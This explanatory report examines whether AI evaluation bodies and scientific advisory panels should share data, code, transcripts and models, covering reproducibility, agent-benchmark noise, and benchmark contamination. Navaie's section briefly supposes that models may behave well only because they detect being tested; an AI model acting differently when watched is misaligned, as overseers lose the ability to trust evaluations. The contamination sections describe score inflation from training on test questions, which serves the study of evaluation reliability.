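# Open data, code and models as requirements for AI evaluators and scientific advisory bodies

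## Which bodies are asked to share, and what they can share

Requirements for open data, code and models oblige an organisation to publish the materials behind its conclusions so that others can check them. These requirements first applied to universities and laboratories, and scientists and legislators now make similar demands of two kinds of organisation that assess artificial intelligence. Evaluation bodies test AI systems and report the results. They may be government institutes, nonprofits, or consortia that maintain a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Scientific advisory bodies are panels of experts that assess existing evidence for governments and usually run no experiments of their own.

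### Two bodies at work

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), an evaluation body that the government set up in November 2023, published a test of three OpenAI models on 1 December 2026. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers attack for practice. This range, Zero Energy, had stronger security controls than the range that an AI model first beat in April, and its designers planted no way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result does not describe the versions that the public uses.

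Government advice followed at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the National Cyber Security Centre, urging organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old system they cannot patch or monitor. Haigh added that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. Still, the advice is costly to follow, and it is based partly on a test on one simulated network. The significance of a phrase like "every completed run" also depends on how many runs broke off and why, which an outsider could check from the records.

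The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), an advisory body, published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Governments want a common base of evidence for such talks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that governments need assessments that take account of politics, but that scientists won't be believed unless they are free from political influence.

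Evaluation bodies also face doubts about their independence, which matter less when readers can rerun their tests. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, La Nación). Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre could alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry, though others think closer ties might bring it more money. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

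### What there is to share

What an evaluation body can share depends first on what it holds. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a developer hand over a model. They recount that in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked developers to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. AISI is free to publish its own software, but not models that belong to developers such as OpenAI.

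| Item | What it is | Who usually holds it | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark content | The questions, answer keys and scoring rules | The evaluation body or the benchmark's maker | Look for wrong answers and ambiguous questions, and give the same test to another model |
| Benchmark design | What the benchmark is meant to measure, and the evidence that it measures it | The evaluation body or the benchmark's maker | Judge whether a score supports the conclusion, and write a fresh test to the same plan |
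| Evaluation code | The software that gives tasks to a model, runs its tools and scores its answers | The evaluation body | Find bugs, and rerun the test with other settings |
| Transcripts | The full record of what a model received, did and answered during a test | The evaluation body, often under an agreement with the developer | Rescore the answers, and see whether a failure came from the model or from a broken tool |
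| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up a trained model | The developer | Run the model and alter it |
| Training data | The text and other material from which the model learned | The developer | Search it for the test's own questions, whose presence (contamination) can inflate a score |
| A panel's record of evidence and interests | The sources it weighed, its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, and its members' financial and professional ties | The scientific advisory body | Trace a claim to its source, and see who stood to gain from it |

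AISI publishes some of its evaluation code. Several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators use its open-source framework, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. A common tool makes scores from two institutes easier to compare, but one bug could affect everyone who uses it, so it matters that anyone can read the code. But a body can publish the framework and still withhold every task it runs with it.

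Benchmark content is harder to share. In October 2026 Scale AI released results from DualChem, a benchmark it built with CAISSI to measure how models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts curated 600 questions, reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them, and Scale tested about 30 models. The best scored roughly 67%. Scale's policy head, Max Fenkell, said that the company withholds the data so that no model has seen it before. Outsiders can therefore learn that the best model got about a third of the answers wrong, but they cannot check whether some were marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key.

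### Reproducing a result and replicating it

Reproducing a result means getting it again from the same materials, either by rerunning the same questions, code and model or by rescoring the same transcripts. Replicating it means asking the same question with new materials to see whether the answer holds. (Some computer scientists have used the two words the other way round.) Rerunning Zero Energy with the same models would be a reproduction. A second team that designed its own hardened network and tested the models on it would be attempting a replication.

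Reproduction requires the evaluation body to share either its benchmark content and evaluation code or its transcripts. Replication needs only the benchmark design and access to the model, so it is still possible when the body keeps its questions secret, but reproduction is not. Reproduction exposes arithmetic slips, software bugs and choices that the report left out, but if the answer key is wrong, a perfect reproduction will return the same wrong score. Replication can expose the bad key, but when a replication fails, nobody knows at first whether the original finding was false or the new questions were just harder.

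Both are harder with AI systems than with a laboratory dataset. A model may answer the same question differently each time, so a reproduction normally aims for a similar average over many runs rather than identical transcripts. A developer may also change or withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers. In the Zero Energy case, the public versions are no substitute because AISI tested with safeguards off. If a public version refuses the test, the refusal is evidence about the safeguards and very little evidence about the finding.

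### Open-weight and fully open models

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, remove some of these obstacles because an outsider can keep a fixed copy of the model. Fully open models also come with the data and code used to train them.

Most models that their developers call open are open-weight models. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) found that developers mostly released only the architecture (the model's structure, written in code) and the final weights. They say a full release also includes the datasets for training, validation and testing; the code for processing data, training and running the model, and running any benchmark tests; and the documentation. These extra items let outsiders investigate where a behaviour came from, or whether the test questions were in the training data. With the weights alone, outsiders can see the model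 answer a question correctly but have to guess whether it was trained on the answer.

White and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse: completeness, which is how many of a model's components the developer releases, and openness, which is whether the licences let people freely use, change and redistribute them. They count GPT-J, an early model from the research group EleutherAI, as open because its licence is permissive. They class BLOOM, from the BigScience collaboration, as only "source-available" because its licence is restrictive, although another well-known classification treats both models as open. Licence restrictions may matter less to evaluators than to businesses, but they can affect someone who wants to alter a model and publish the altered version as part of a check.

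Open-weight models also lag behind the newest closed models. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. So outsiders can study models fairly close to those that worry governments, but the models in the latest official report stay with their developers.

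### Degrees of release

Publishing everything and publishing nothing are the two ends of a range:

1. Public release. Anyone can obtain the material, subject at most to a licence.
2. Public release after a delay. The holder publishes later, for instance once it has retired a set of questions. Outsiders get the whole check, though perhaps after a government has acted on the result.
3. Controlled access. Approved people see the material under conditions, such as a promise not to pass it on.
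4. Access inside a secure enclave, which is hardware that keeps data encrypted while computing on it and can prove which software it runs. An outsider can run a computation on the material and receive the result without reading the material.
5. No release. The body publishes its conclusion, and readers take the rest on trust.

A body can choose a different degree of openness for each item, and most arguments about openness go better when the parties say which item they mean. Scale published DualChem's scores but withheld its questions. In July 2026, NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that offers exclusive data for grading models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A rule requiring public release of that data would defeat the purpose of the service.

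### FAIR data

The best-known standard for sharing research data allows for all this. Wilkinson, Dumontier and colleagues (2016), in *The FAIR Guiding Principles for scientific data management and stewardship*, set out four properties that grew out of a 2014 workshop in Leiden:

- Findable: the data have a permanent identifier and a description (metadata) that people and search software can locate.
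- Accessible: someone who has found the data can learn how to get them, including any steps for gaining permission.
- Interoperable: the data use shared formats and vocabularies, so that other people's software can read them and combine them with other data.
- Reusable: the data carry a clear licence and enough detail about their origin for someone else to use them properly.

The principles also cover the algorithms and workflows behind the data, which for an evaluation body would include its evaluation code.

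None of the four FAIR principles requires data to be public. The "A" stands for "accessible under well defined conditions", according to GO FAIR's *What is the difference between “FAIR data” and “Open data”*, which lists personal privacy, national security and competitiveness as legitimate reasons to keep data from the public. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that highly sensitive data can achieve a high degree of "FAIRness" without being published if they have a full public description and clear rules for requesting access. The maker of a secret benchmark could meet that standard by posting a permanent entry that gives the number of questions, what they cover, who wrote them, and how researchers can apply to see them. The entry could use Croissant, a standard format for describing machine-learning datasets from the consortium MLCommons. Search engines can find datasets described in this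 format, according to Norori, Albornoz and McBride (2025) in *Data and AI for science*.

Public data often fall short of the FAIR principles. White and colleagues cite a count in which 72% of the datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and data, had no licence. Anyone can download these datasets, but without a licence users can't be sure what they are allowed to do with them.

FAIR does little to make a body share data if it simply prefers secrecy. GO FAIR says that how far to make data available is "entirely at the discretion of the data owner". An evaluation body could describe its test set perfectly, publish its application procedure, and still reject every applicant. With FAIR, though, outsiders would at least know that the material exists and what to ask for.

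### How binding a rule is

Anyone who wants more than that needs a binding rule. The strongest is a law, which applies whether or not the body agrees and which a court or regulator can enforce.

The next kind of requirement is a condition that a body accepts in return for something, usually money or publication. The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme told the researchers it funded to keep data "as open as possible and as closed as necessary", a phrase that *The “A” of FAIR* applies to health records, where openness speeds research and closure protects patients. Scientific journals and conferences also set conditions. These conditions work well on academics but rather poorly on a government institute, which gets its budget from its own ministry and can publish reports on its own website. AISI's study of how AI models persuade people appeared in the journal *Science*, which has rules on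 sharing data and code, but AISI published its Zero Energy report on its own site, where it sets the rules itself.

The next strongest requirement is a body's own procedure. It may be detailed and staff may follow it faithfully, but whoever wrote it can drop it. CAISSI's silence in 2026 shows how easily a body can stop publishing when no outside rule requires it to.

Voluntary guidance has the least force. Examples include the FAIR principles, the framework of White and colleagues, and UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on Open Science. Such guidance still has some effect, because funders and legislators borrow from it when they write stricter rules.

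### Where the demand came from

The pressure on AI evaluators to share comes from two sources. The older is the open science movement, which holds that scientists should make their papers, data, code and methods available for others to use and check. The 2003 Berlin Declaration on Open Access was an early landmark, and several hundred institutions have signed it, according to NFDI4Culture's *The FAIR Principles are not necessarily about open data*. Funders then began to write data sharing into their grants. The European Commission now has a working group on how AI and open science fit together, and RAISE's *Open Science & Trustworthy AI* sets out its remit.

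The other source is a series of complaints within AI research. Researchers published striking results without the code that produced them, and colleagues often could not rebuild the systems from the written descriptions. Conferences responded with checklists on which authors state what they have released, including one for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2019. In 2020 a group of scientists objected in print after Google researchers described a breast cancer screening system in *Nature* without releasing its code. White and colleagues made a similar complaint about evaluation in 2024, writing that outsiders often could not reproduce the test results that came with open models because the developers had disclosed too little about how they got them.

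## How shared code, data and transcripts let others check a result

Evaluation bodies make mistakes, and the main argument for compulsory sharing is that outsiders can catch those mistakes only if they have the materials. The argument runs through four steps, each of which needs different items:

1. Rerun the test. An outsider gives the same tasks to the same model, which takes the benchmark content, the evaluation code, the settings and access to the model.
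2. Compare the scores. The published average is enough to show that something differs, and scores for each task show where.
3. Find the error. The outsider reads the transcripts to see what the model did, then checks the scoring code and answer key to see whether the test marked it fairly.
4. Correct it. The body repairs the fault and reissues the score. For this it needs a channel where people can report faults, and version numbers that tell readers which older scores the fault affected.

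Sharing code, data and transcripts doesn't guarantee that anyone will check a result. Someone has to find the time and money for a rerun, and the evaluator or advisory body has to be willing to admit a mistake. But without these materials, even a determined outsider gets stuck, typically when two scores disagree and nobody can tell why.

### Rerunning a test of an AI agent

Terminal-Bench is a public benchmark for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. The agent does each task by typing commands into a computer. Each task runs in a container, a closed-off software environment with its own allowance of memory and processor time. Suppose an outsider wants to check a report that some model scored 60%.

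| What the stranger needs | What can happen to the score without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The developer may have changed the model behind the same name |
| Prompts | Clearer instructions or extra hints can help the model solve more tasks |
| Tools | An agent that can't install software may fail tasks that the original agent solved |
| Limits on time, memory and tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) | The agent may run out before it finishes |
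| Number of attempts | The best of five attempts looks better than the average of five |
| Scoring code | A stricter checker can reject answers that the original accepted |
| Transcripts | The stranger sees that the scores differ, but not what the agent did differently |

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much one unclear setting can affect benchmark scores. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on a server cluster in Google's cloud and got scores that did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the computing setup, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark's makers had published a recommended memory and processor allowance for each task, but Anthropic's system killed a container as soon as it exceeded the allowance, while the leaderboard's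 system tolerated brief excesses.

Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks, with the same surrounding software, under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap. The score rose by 6 percentage points from the tightest setting to the loosest. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, the extra resources mostly stopped containers from crashing. Failures caused by the setup fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score hardly moved because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points because the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models avoid this problem by writing the mathematics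 from scratch. The resource setting can therefore affect how models rank against each other as well as their individual scores.

Anthropic tested this thoroughly only on its own models. The effect was smaller on a set of 227 software-repair problems, where giving the agent five times the memory added 1.54 points. Still, the company advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points until they know the setups match.

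The number of runs matters about as much. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems. The score from a single run per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's output. If two equally good systems each get one run, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points per score, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a 2-point "improvement" will often appear by chance. Averaging five runs for each system reduces the standard deviation of the gap to a little under 1 point.

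*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also recommends pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. If a model solves a task 60% of the time, its pass@3 is 94% and its pass^3 is 22%. Someone checking the result who doesn't know which measure the evaluators reported could get a very different number, even if neither side made an error.

In this case the rerun led to a correction. Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method for version 4.0, giving tasks plenty of headroom to find limits that would not distort the result, and set a flat time limit of eight hours. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's report, ran the calibration. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks after users or their own runs exposed unclear instructions and unreliable checkers, and removed 8 more, two of them because solutions had become public. People can now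 tell from the version number what to do with old scores. A change in the first number means the tasks or the agent's environment changed, so people must rerun the test. A change in only the second number means the scoring changed, so people can regrade the work agents have already done. A change in the third number leaves old scores valid.

All of this depended on public tasks, public run data, and an outsider with a lot of computing power and its own reasons to care about the score. Most benchmarks won't attract such an outsider.

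### The dispute over Google Health's breast cancer system

Before anyone tested agents this way, scientists were already arguing over whether this kind of supporting code should be public. In 2020 Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google Health reported in *Nature* that their system could beat radiologists, in some settings, at finding breast cancer in screening images. They did not release the training code, which they said depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware. They said their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software.

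Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, went through that description and found gaps. The system combined three neural networks. For two of them the article omitted the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the weights) and the length of training. It also left out the settings for the random alterations that the team had made to the training images. Haibe-Kains and colleagues asked Google for several things:

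- the code and its documentation, even if the code would not run outside Google
- small artificial examples to show how to process new data
- the trained model, with protections so that nobody could extract patients' details from it
- if the images had to stay private, the model's predictions and the correct labels, so that others could redo the statistics
- if even that was impossible, a way for a few independent investigators to see the data and verify the analysis

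Without these, they wrote, the article was "a promotion of a closed technology".

In a reply published alongside, McKinney and colleagues pointed out that any researcher could apply for the larger of their two datasets, a British collection called OPTIMAM, and that another group had already published results from it. The American images belonged to a hospital system, whose review board had approved sharing them with one trusted party, so Google had no right to pass them on. They said that most of their work used open-source components, and that the remaining code was "of scant scientific value" because it moved data and coordinated Google's computers. They declined to release the model because regulators often class such software as a medical device, because the model's weights might reveal something about patients, and because medical technology has to remain "a sustainable venture". They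 did supply the missing settings in an addendum.

The reply on data is reasonable, because researchers can't share data they don't own. The reply on code is weaker, because outsiders couldn't judge whether the withheld part was scientifically trivial. Anthropic's experiment showed that even non-scientific code, such as code for managing containers, can change a score by 6 points. McKinney and colleagues gave the least attention to the request for predictions and labels, only urging caution with anything derived from patient data. An AI evaluator could do the equivalent by publishing the model's answer and mark for each question, which would give outsiders a partial check even when the questions have to stay secret.

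### The case for release before publication

The strongest current case for early and full release is Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which argues that safety researchers should register their plans and release their code, data, saved copies of the model and evaluation software before they publish.

Navaie argues that a claim about safety is harder to support than a claim about ability. Developers can prove that a model can write working code by showing the code. To establish that a model will not help with an attack or deceive its users, researchers have to look for failures and find none, so the conclusion is only as reliable as the search. Readers learn less from a 99.9% pass rate than from the cases in the other 0.1%. Some models may also behave well because they detect that they are being tested. Navaie concludes that one team's clean result should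 count as provisional until other teams have tried hard to disprove it and failed.

He also tried to measure how rarely that happens. In a pilot, he read ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems' goals and behaviour acceptable to humans. Nine discussed their own limitations seriously, and only one met his standard for transparency. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie says that ten papers coded by one person can't support much. The measure is also harsh, because a paper can't cite a replication done after it appears. Still, it would be surprising if outside checks were common.

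Navaie supports his proposal with comparisons to other fields, some of which fit better than others. One comparison is with clinical trial registries. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, which lets readers see if a company has dropped an outcome that went badly. An AI evaluator could likewise register which models it will test, how many runs it will make and what it will count as a failure. But a registry holds only the plan, and companies don't have to publish their patients' records. Navaie also notes that drug companies publish protocols and adverse-event data but not how they make the product. So the comparison supports advance registration and complete reporting better than it supports releasing saved models.

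A model may also train on published test material and then score better, whereas a drug works the same whether or not its trial protocol is public. Registering a sealed, dated plan and opening it later would avoid part of this problem.

The other comparison is with safety engineering. Aviation software standards require evidence that reviewers can inspect in full, but the reviewer is normally a certifying authority, and aircraft makers don't publish the source code of their flight controls. Aviation is therefore a better precedent for giving a competent inspector full access than for publishing everything. AISI is in a much weaker position than an aviation regulator because it can't make a developer hand over a model. Aviation also has a long record of accidents and a good understanding of how parts fail. Navaie accepts that AI has neither, so he uses aviation's target of less than one catastrophic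 failure in a billion flight hours only as an analogy.

His detailed scheme is milder than his headline principle. A team may redact, restrict or delay release, but it must then list what it withheld, give its reasons, explain how a vetted outsider can get access, and set a date or condition for reconsidering. A committee that includes someone unconnected with the study signs the decision by name and records it in a public log. Anyone can challenge the decision, which then goes to a new committee, at least half of whose members took no part in the original one. Exploratory work has light requirements, while the full set applies to claims that people use to justify deployment or government policy, which would cover most of what a government institute publishes.

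The proposal's rule is to release the material, or explain why not and offer another form of access. This seems to be its most useful part for evaluation bodies, since it accommodates those with a good reason for secrecy and makes it easier to spot those without one. Nobody knows yet if it works. Navaie had raters score eight papers against his criteria, and they agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). That suggests reviewers can apply the criteria consistently, but it doesn't show that papers meeting them are right more often.

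### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) ask for less than Navaie does but have built more. They reviewed 52 papers on how to report AI evaluations, interviewed people who produce or use the results, and made a standard record to accompany a score. The record covers how the test was designed and run, whether the data are available, and what others would need to reproduce the test. Evaluators can leave fields blank, because even a partial record can be compared with others. A body that keeps its questions private could still report its settings and the terms of access to its data.

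Each score also has a path showing exactly what it measures. For example, the path for GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, shows that the figure is its accuracy on one subset of a 500-question version.

Reuel and colleagues then ran their tool over about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases the record lacked at least one basic setting needed for a rerun, such as the temperature, the prompt template or the maximum answer length. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same thing, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

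Software and volunteers collected the records behind these figures, so a setting that a developer mentioned somewhere in a long document may be marked as missing. Even so, the divergence figure is a good argument for the cards. When two organisations report different results, readers first need to know whether they ran the same test, and they can't tell without the settings.

### How existing rules work

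Scientific conferences and journals have had sharing rules for years, and their experience suggests what a rule for evaluators could achieve.

The NeurIPS conference at first encouraged authors to share code and used a checklist introduced by Joelle Pineau, who later signed the comment on Google Health. According to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020), about 75% of the papers accepted in 2019 came with code. The checklist is still compulsory, but authors can answer "No" to the question about code if they justify it. For its main track, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors who submit code that others can't run to explain why, and accepts reasons such as a need for special hardware or paid software.

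NeurIPS has a stricter rule for papers in its evaluation track. It requires code at submission when the main contribution is reusable software, such as a benchmark suite or a test environment, because reviewers can't assess the claims without inspecting the code. A paper that analyses other people's benchmarks doesn't have to include code if it gives enough detail. Organisers can reject a paper without review if its code or data are inaccessible, and both must be public for accepted papers. This makes it hard to publish a benchmark in the track while keeping its questions secret.

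Few reviewers have time to run what they receive. MLSys, a conference on computing systems for machine learning, has a separate committee for this. The conference's *Call for Artifact Evaluations* invites authors with accepted papers to submit their materials, which the committee keeps confidential. The committee tests whether the software works and whether it reproduces the paper's main results. Authors choose whether to take part, but this shows that a third party can rerun a result without the code being public.

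Journals have measured compliance more carefully. *Science* requires authors to make their data and code available, with exceptions for security and privacy. It commissioned the company DataSeer to scan 2,680 papers from 2021 to 2024 with language-processing software. Every paper had a statement on data availability, and 69% had actually shared data. In the journal's first editorial of 2026 the editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, called the early results "encouraging", as Phelan (2026), in *First Editorial of 2026*, reports. The underlying dataset, *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025), gives more detail and compares two other publishers:

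| | *Science* | PLOS | Taylor & Francis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that shared data in any form | 69% | 74% | 24% |
| Papers that put data in a repository | 56% | 26% | 11% |
| Papers that shared code, out of those that produced any | 41% | 29% | 8% |

About 6% of the *Science* papers had no data to share, so compliance among the rest was closer to 73%. Compliance was much lower for code, which outside checkers would need most to verify an evaluator's results.

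Because *Science* published the dataset, outsiders can check these numbers too. The accompanying notes define Taylor & Francis's first two figures in identical words, although the figures are 24% and 11%, so at least one definition is presumably wrong. The error may not matter much, but outsiders could not have found it from a press release.

STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals* also reports that many *Science* authors had left out the values behind their graphs or the code to run their software, and some had pointed to data that was not yet public when the paper came out. The journal is tightening its requirement for the values behind graphs from 2026. Shared data may also be hard to use. IOP Publishing's *Data sharing* found that 72% of its physics articles from 2024 shared their data, but only 18% of those met the FAIR criteria.

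Requiring authors to include a data availability statement does not ensure that the data are available. The American Meteorological Society requires a statement but does not check that the data are there. According to *The Observed Availability of Data and Code in Earth Science*, studies of journals without such a check find open data for about a third to a half of articles. *Science* does better, but it has more staff per paper than most journals can afford. None of these figures measures how many results others reproduced.

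### Inspect

Inspect, AISI's evaluation software, has made sharing easier, and rules matter less when sharing is easy. AISI released the code in May 2024. Inspect runs a model through a structured set of tasks, scores the answers, and saves detailed logs of each run, so evaluators already have the settings and transcripts that a checker needs. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made tests, and over 240 people have contributed to the main software. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has built its own open-source platform on Inspect.

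In June 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which explains how the rest of its setup isolates untrusted code, manages calls to model providers and hosts large models. Memory limits affected Terminal-Bench scores, so the playbook may help people check a result as much as the tests themselves do.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, from November 2024, explains why the evaluator replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Staff had found it painful to translate their tests into whatever framework a partner used, and saw no sense in several teams each building the same secure environments. They also worried that a general tool would suit their work less well than one they had built for it, that new features might take longer to arrive, and that moving their existing tests could take weeks and introduce bugs. They would also lose control over design, and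 their own framework put more weight on type safety (automatic checks that the code handles the right kinds of data). They chose Inspect partly because of the quality of its team, who often answered complex questions within hours and had many requested features working the next morning.

Apollo's list leaves out the risk that a bug in a common tool will affect everyone who uses it. Because of this risk, agreement between two Inspect users is weaker evidence than agreement between teams with separate software. For most purposes, easy reproduction is probably worth the risk, as long as a few teams keep their own tools.

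### What sharing cannot fix

Outsiders can't rerun a test on a model that its developer has changed or withdrawn, even if all the code, data and transcripts are shared. They also have less control over test conditions than the developer does. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to shift with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it had not measured the effect. A developer can avoid this by reserving machines for its own tests, which an outside evaluator usually can't do.

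Repeated runs deal with the randomness, but they are expensive. The 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, about 426,000 per run. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard, the entry for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 alone used 21.6 billion tokens, and the entry for its Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. At an average of one dollar per million tokens, the Sonnet entry would cost about $21,600, and anyone checking several models would have to pay on that scale for each. Terminal-Bench's maintainers paid for their leaderboard runs with grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute, so companies that build the models helped pay for testing them.

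Anyone can rescore shared transcripts without paying to run the model again, even after the developer has withdrawn it. But transcripts can't show whether the model would have done better with a better prompt or a longer time limit, which is often what a government most wants to know about a dangerous ability. Testing that requires access to the model.

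## How publishing test questions makes scores unreliable

Anyone who reruns a test needs its questions, but once the questions are public, developers may train their next models on them. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This is the main scientific argument against full release, and it applies to transcripts as well as benchmark content, because transcripts contain the questions and often the correct answers.

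### From a public repository to a higher score

Django, a free toolkit for building websites, once mistakenly accepted usernames that ended with a line break. Someone reported the fault, and a contributor fixed it by changing the end of a search pattern in two places. The report and the fix stayed public on GitHub, where crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) could collect them for training sets.

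SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of software repairs, uses the report as a test question. The model receives the report and the code from before the correction, and has to write its own fix. The correction was already public by then, and the benchmark published another copy. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), when OpenAI later asked Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, for the task by its identification number, the model returned details of the report, the corrected pattern and the line numbers of the change.

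Publishing test questions can make scores unreliable even if nobody cheats. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its predictions of text, and the model may learn to reproduce passages that appear often in the training data. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks and found over 85% of their source repositories in The Stack v2, the largest public collection of code for training. For more than half of the test questions, later versions of the repository still contained the fix.

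Developers can also tune a model to a test they know. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, describe this as a game in which the benchmark's maker moves first and the developer then adapts the model to the benchmark, for instance in the later stages of training. The crudest method is to train on the questions themselves. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures how much this raises scores. A small open model averaged 42.5% over six benchmarks when fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% when fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks. Training on 1.2 million clean examples gave a higher average, 61.2%, but took far more training, and the contaminated model still scored 7 points higher on one mathematics benchmark.

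Subtler tuning, such as trying many versions of a model and keeping the one that scores best, may do less harm than expected. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes as surprising some earlier findings on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that thousands of papers had reused. When researchers collected new test images, the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. But those models learned from a fixed training set that left out the test images, whereas language models now train on much of the public internet, which may include published test questions.

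### The arithmetic of a leak

Suppose a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and answers those correctly with probability *m*. On the rest it succeeds at its true rate, *a*. Its expected score is:

score = *cm* + (1 − *c*)*a*

With *c* = 0.3, *m* = 0.95 and *a* = 0.40, the memorised questions contribute 28.5 points and the others 28, so the model scores 56.5% instead of 40%. The inflation equals *c*(*m* − *a*), which means that the same leak helps a weak model more than a strong one:

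| True ability | Score with 30% of questions memorised | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42.5% | 22.5 points |
| 40% | 56.5% | 16.5 points |
| 60% | 70.5% | 10.5 points |
| 80% | 84.5% | 4.5 points |

If two models have memorised the same share of the questions, their scores move closer together. A real gap of 40 points between the second and fourth rows shrinks to 28. If only one model has memorised questions, the ranking can reverse. A clean model with a true ability of 50% would place below the contaminated model with a true ability of 40%.

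Solving the formula for *a* requires *c*, which outsiders rarely know because developers seldom publish their training data. The formula also assumes that the leaked questions are typical of the whole test. The inflation is smaller if they are mostly easy, because the model would have answered many of them anyway, and larger if they are hard. Hard questions matter most when evaluators compare leading models. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that on an ageing benchmark most of the useful information comes from the few questions that are still difficult and unexposed. If every leading model solves the same 450 of 500 questions, the other 50 decide the ranking, and a model that has memorised ten of those can gain up to 2 percentage points on its rivals.

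### Evidence from old problems and planted copies

The simplest way to look for memorisation is to compare a model's results on questions from before and after its training data ends. In a 2023 check cited by Truong and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 0 of 10 recent ones. If the ten successes had been spread at random over the 20 problems, all of them would fall on the older ones about once in 185,000 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the recent problems may have been harder, and 20 problems is a very small sample. Another early method was to hide answers in MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and ask the model to fill them in. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 filled in the missing text 57% of the time, well above chance. Newer models solve far harder problems,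 including some that nobody had solved before, so memorisation can't fully explain their progress.

Comparisons of this kind can't show how much leaked text it takes to raise a score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by training dozens of small language models from scratch on data containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH. Scores barely changed with up to about 10 copies, but jumped to the maximum at around 100. Larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies.

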